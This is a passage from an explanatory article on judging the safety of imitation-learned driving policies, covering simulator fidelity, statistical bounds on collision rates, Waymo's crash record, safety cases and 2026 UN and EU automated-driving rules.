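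### Will the policy meet the states on which it was scored?

The policy's errors take it to views that the expert never recorded, and changes in light, roads or traffic add more. Scoring the policy on states it reaches itself, as DAgger does, addresses part of this problem. Another option is to narrow the safety claim to specified conditions instead of widening the tests. Regulators call the conditions a system is designed for its *operational design domain*, which can specify places, weather, times of day and types of traffic.

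Gao and colleagues recorded their parking demonstrations only in sunshine at noon, and every obstacle was stationary. A claim limited to those conditions is easier to defend if something prevents the car from operating outside them. It would also cover much less than what the EU tests. The European Commission's list for parking includes sloping ground, another vehicle cutting into the space during the manoeuvre, and a pedestrian walking out from behind an obstruction. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex adds further specifications for automated valet parking.

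Even in a narrower domain, the policy's own errors can take the car off the expert's path, so a test also needs closed-loop drives that begin away from that path. Ideally, someone other than the developer chooses the conditions. Under the EU rules, the approval authority picks the combinations of speed, target position and road curvature. Manufacturers must also devise scenarios beyond the standard list, covering ordinary traffic, rare critical events and failures of the system's own parts.

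### Does the simulator behave like the road?

Simulated tyres that grip too well are enough to make this premise false. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the real one manages only 6. From 8 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 4 metres and the real one in 5.3. With the same key presses, a policy that stops a metre short of a crossing in the simulator would stop a third of a metre into the crossing on the road. Gao and colleagues name sensor noise and delays in the car's controls as further reasons their parking policy might not transfer.

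However, a simulator has to be accurate only in the respects that matter to the claim, and it can create events that are too dangerous to stage on a road or too rare to wait for. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls closed-loop simulation critical for this reason. The company considers replayed recordings insufficient because the traffic in them doesn't react to the car.

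The EU regulation allows simulation as evidence but not as the only evidence. Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible by documenting five properties:

- what the tools can do and what risks come with them
- how closely they reproduce real data
- whether the data and algorithms are sound
- what training their users need
- whether they suit the vehicle and its operating conditions

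The outcome sets an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator's results. An amendment to the UN rules from June 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), similarly requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

A good test for a small project would be to use the simulator to predict a physical car's paths, stopping distances and delays on a set of bends and emergency stops, then run the same manoeuvres with the car and compare the results. Agreement on dry tarmac at low speed would support claims only about those conditions. A keyboard project run entirely in CARLA can only make claims about driving in that simulator.

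### How many failures could the tests have missed?

Gao and colleagues' best policy collided in 11 of 384 parking attempts, or 2.9%. Another 384 attempts would probably have given a different figure, so a range is more informative. For $k$ failures in $n$ attempts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

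It gives a range of about 1.6% to 5.1%.

A perfect result would also have left room for doubt. If the true collision rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ attempts in a row without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 384 attempts, $p$ is about 0.8%. Someone who parked twice a day at that rate would hit something roughly every two months.

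Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but ten of the eleven collisions happened in two of the sixteen test slots. The collision rate was 21% in those two slots and 0.3% in the other fourteen, so the overall rate of 2.9% depends heavily on which slots were tested. For a claim about parking slots in general, the sample is the sixteen slots, so the standard error has to be calculated across slots. This doubles it from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, about the precision that 90 independent attempts would give.

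The same formula applies to held-out frames. If a keyboard policy predicted the right key on each of 71,000 independent frames, the size of Kieto's held-out set, its true error rate could still be 3 in 71,000. At 20 decisions a second, that is about three wrong decisions an hour.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads, where there were about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, testers would need this many miles without a death:

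$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8}\right)} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before cars go on sale.

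Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, defends the calculation against critics who call it simplistic, saying it correctly answers a narrow question. The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and that distance driven without an accident is the only evidence. Other evidence could reduce the distance needed, while a software update undermines the assumption of an unchanged system. The lower speed limit in the parking study also changed the system, so combining the earlier 96 attempts with the 384 would mix results from two systems.

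RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing cars before such proof exists would let them improve sooner and save more lives overall, although a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry altogether.

The EU regulation suggests an indicative target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. Supporting that with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years. Cornelisse and colleagues simulated 63 years of driving in 15 hours on one graphics card, and at that speed 3,400 years would take about a month. Their simulator didn't render camera images, so testing a policy that drives from images would take much longer. More importantly, a month of simulation gives strong evidence about the crash rate in the simulator, and that result applies to real roads only as far as the simulator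 matches them.

### What a road record can establish

Waymo runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas. It publishes its own crash statistics and has a commercial interest in good results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

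| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That count is small, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 9 crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the US average rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would barely show that the cars were no worse than average. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

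The human figures come from all drivers in each area, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo adjusts the figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human any-injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

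Outsiders can check the calculation because Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that the federal regulator requires and offers the underlying data for download. Some of the research was a collaboration with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out another limit, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

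This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver where they operate, but it doesn't support the argument from accuracy, because a whole system produced that record. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and a separate program checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A keyboard-trained policy that matched the same human actions would have none of that protection.

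The company uses a *safety case*, rather than the record, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument prepared before release.

### Safety cases and the rules in late 2026

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives the reasoning and evidence for each. For the parking policy, the top claim might be that the car parks in one specific car park, in daylight and below 7.5 km/h, with fewer than one collision in a thousand attempts. The claims below it would cover the slots tested, the brakes, the simulator and what happens when a pedestrian appears. A good score on held-out recordings would support a claim near the bottom, that the network learned from correctly recorded data. The top claim would fail on the existing results, since it requires a collision rate below 0.1% and the lower end of the measured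 range is 1.6%.

Two voluntary standards guide this kind of work. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including whether the tools used to produce the evidence can be trusted. It doesn't set numerical pass marks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it.

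Governments have now built the safety case into international rules. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task under specified conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how the texts differ legally. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and those countries recognize one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force.

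UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new framework would take effect in about a month, but the binding text will take longer. The United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to what will be UN Regulation No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

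Both texts require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their cars after release. Manufacturers must also combine simulation, track tests and real-world driving. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is sufficient. Regulators are still discussing how far virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. According to a meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the open questions include how credible a simulation must be and how large a safety margin is needed to account for its uncertainty.

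An open-loop accuracy score could appear in such a file, but only as a small part of it.

### Where accuracy is useful

Measuring accuracy is an easy way to find faults before the policy drives. Besides comparing the policy with one that never steers, a developer can score each recording separately. If one recording scores far below the others, its steering signs may be reversed or its labels paired with the wrong images. The frames with the largest errors can show which situations the network hasn't learned.

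It also helps with changes that shouldn't affect driving. After moving a trained network to another computer or rewriting the program that shrinks its images, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same recording. Any difference in their outputs beyond rounding means the change altered the policy.

The third use is deciding which networks to test in closed loop. A run of 384 parking attempts at 22 seconds each takes about two and a third hours of simulated time, so testing 20 saved networks would take nearly two days. Gao and colleagues skipped this test for a network whose learning rate made the training loss swing up and down.

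Screening works best for removing clear failures. Among the six parking networks trained on version 1B of the dataset, keeping the three with the lowest held-out loss would have kept the best network but also the second-worst, and would have discarded one of the two that tied for second place. The five networks trained on version 1C were closer together, with success rates from 72.9% to 77.1%. The one with the lowest loss tied for the lowest success rate, although a gap of four attempts in 96 could easily be chance. A developer whose networks have similar scores should therefore test all of them by driving and choose between them based on the results.
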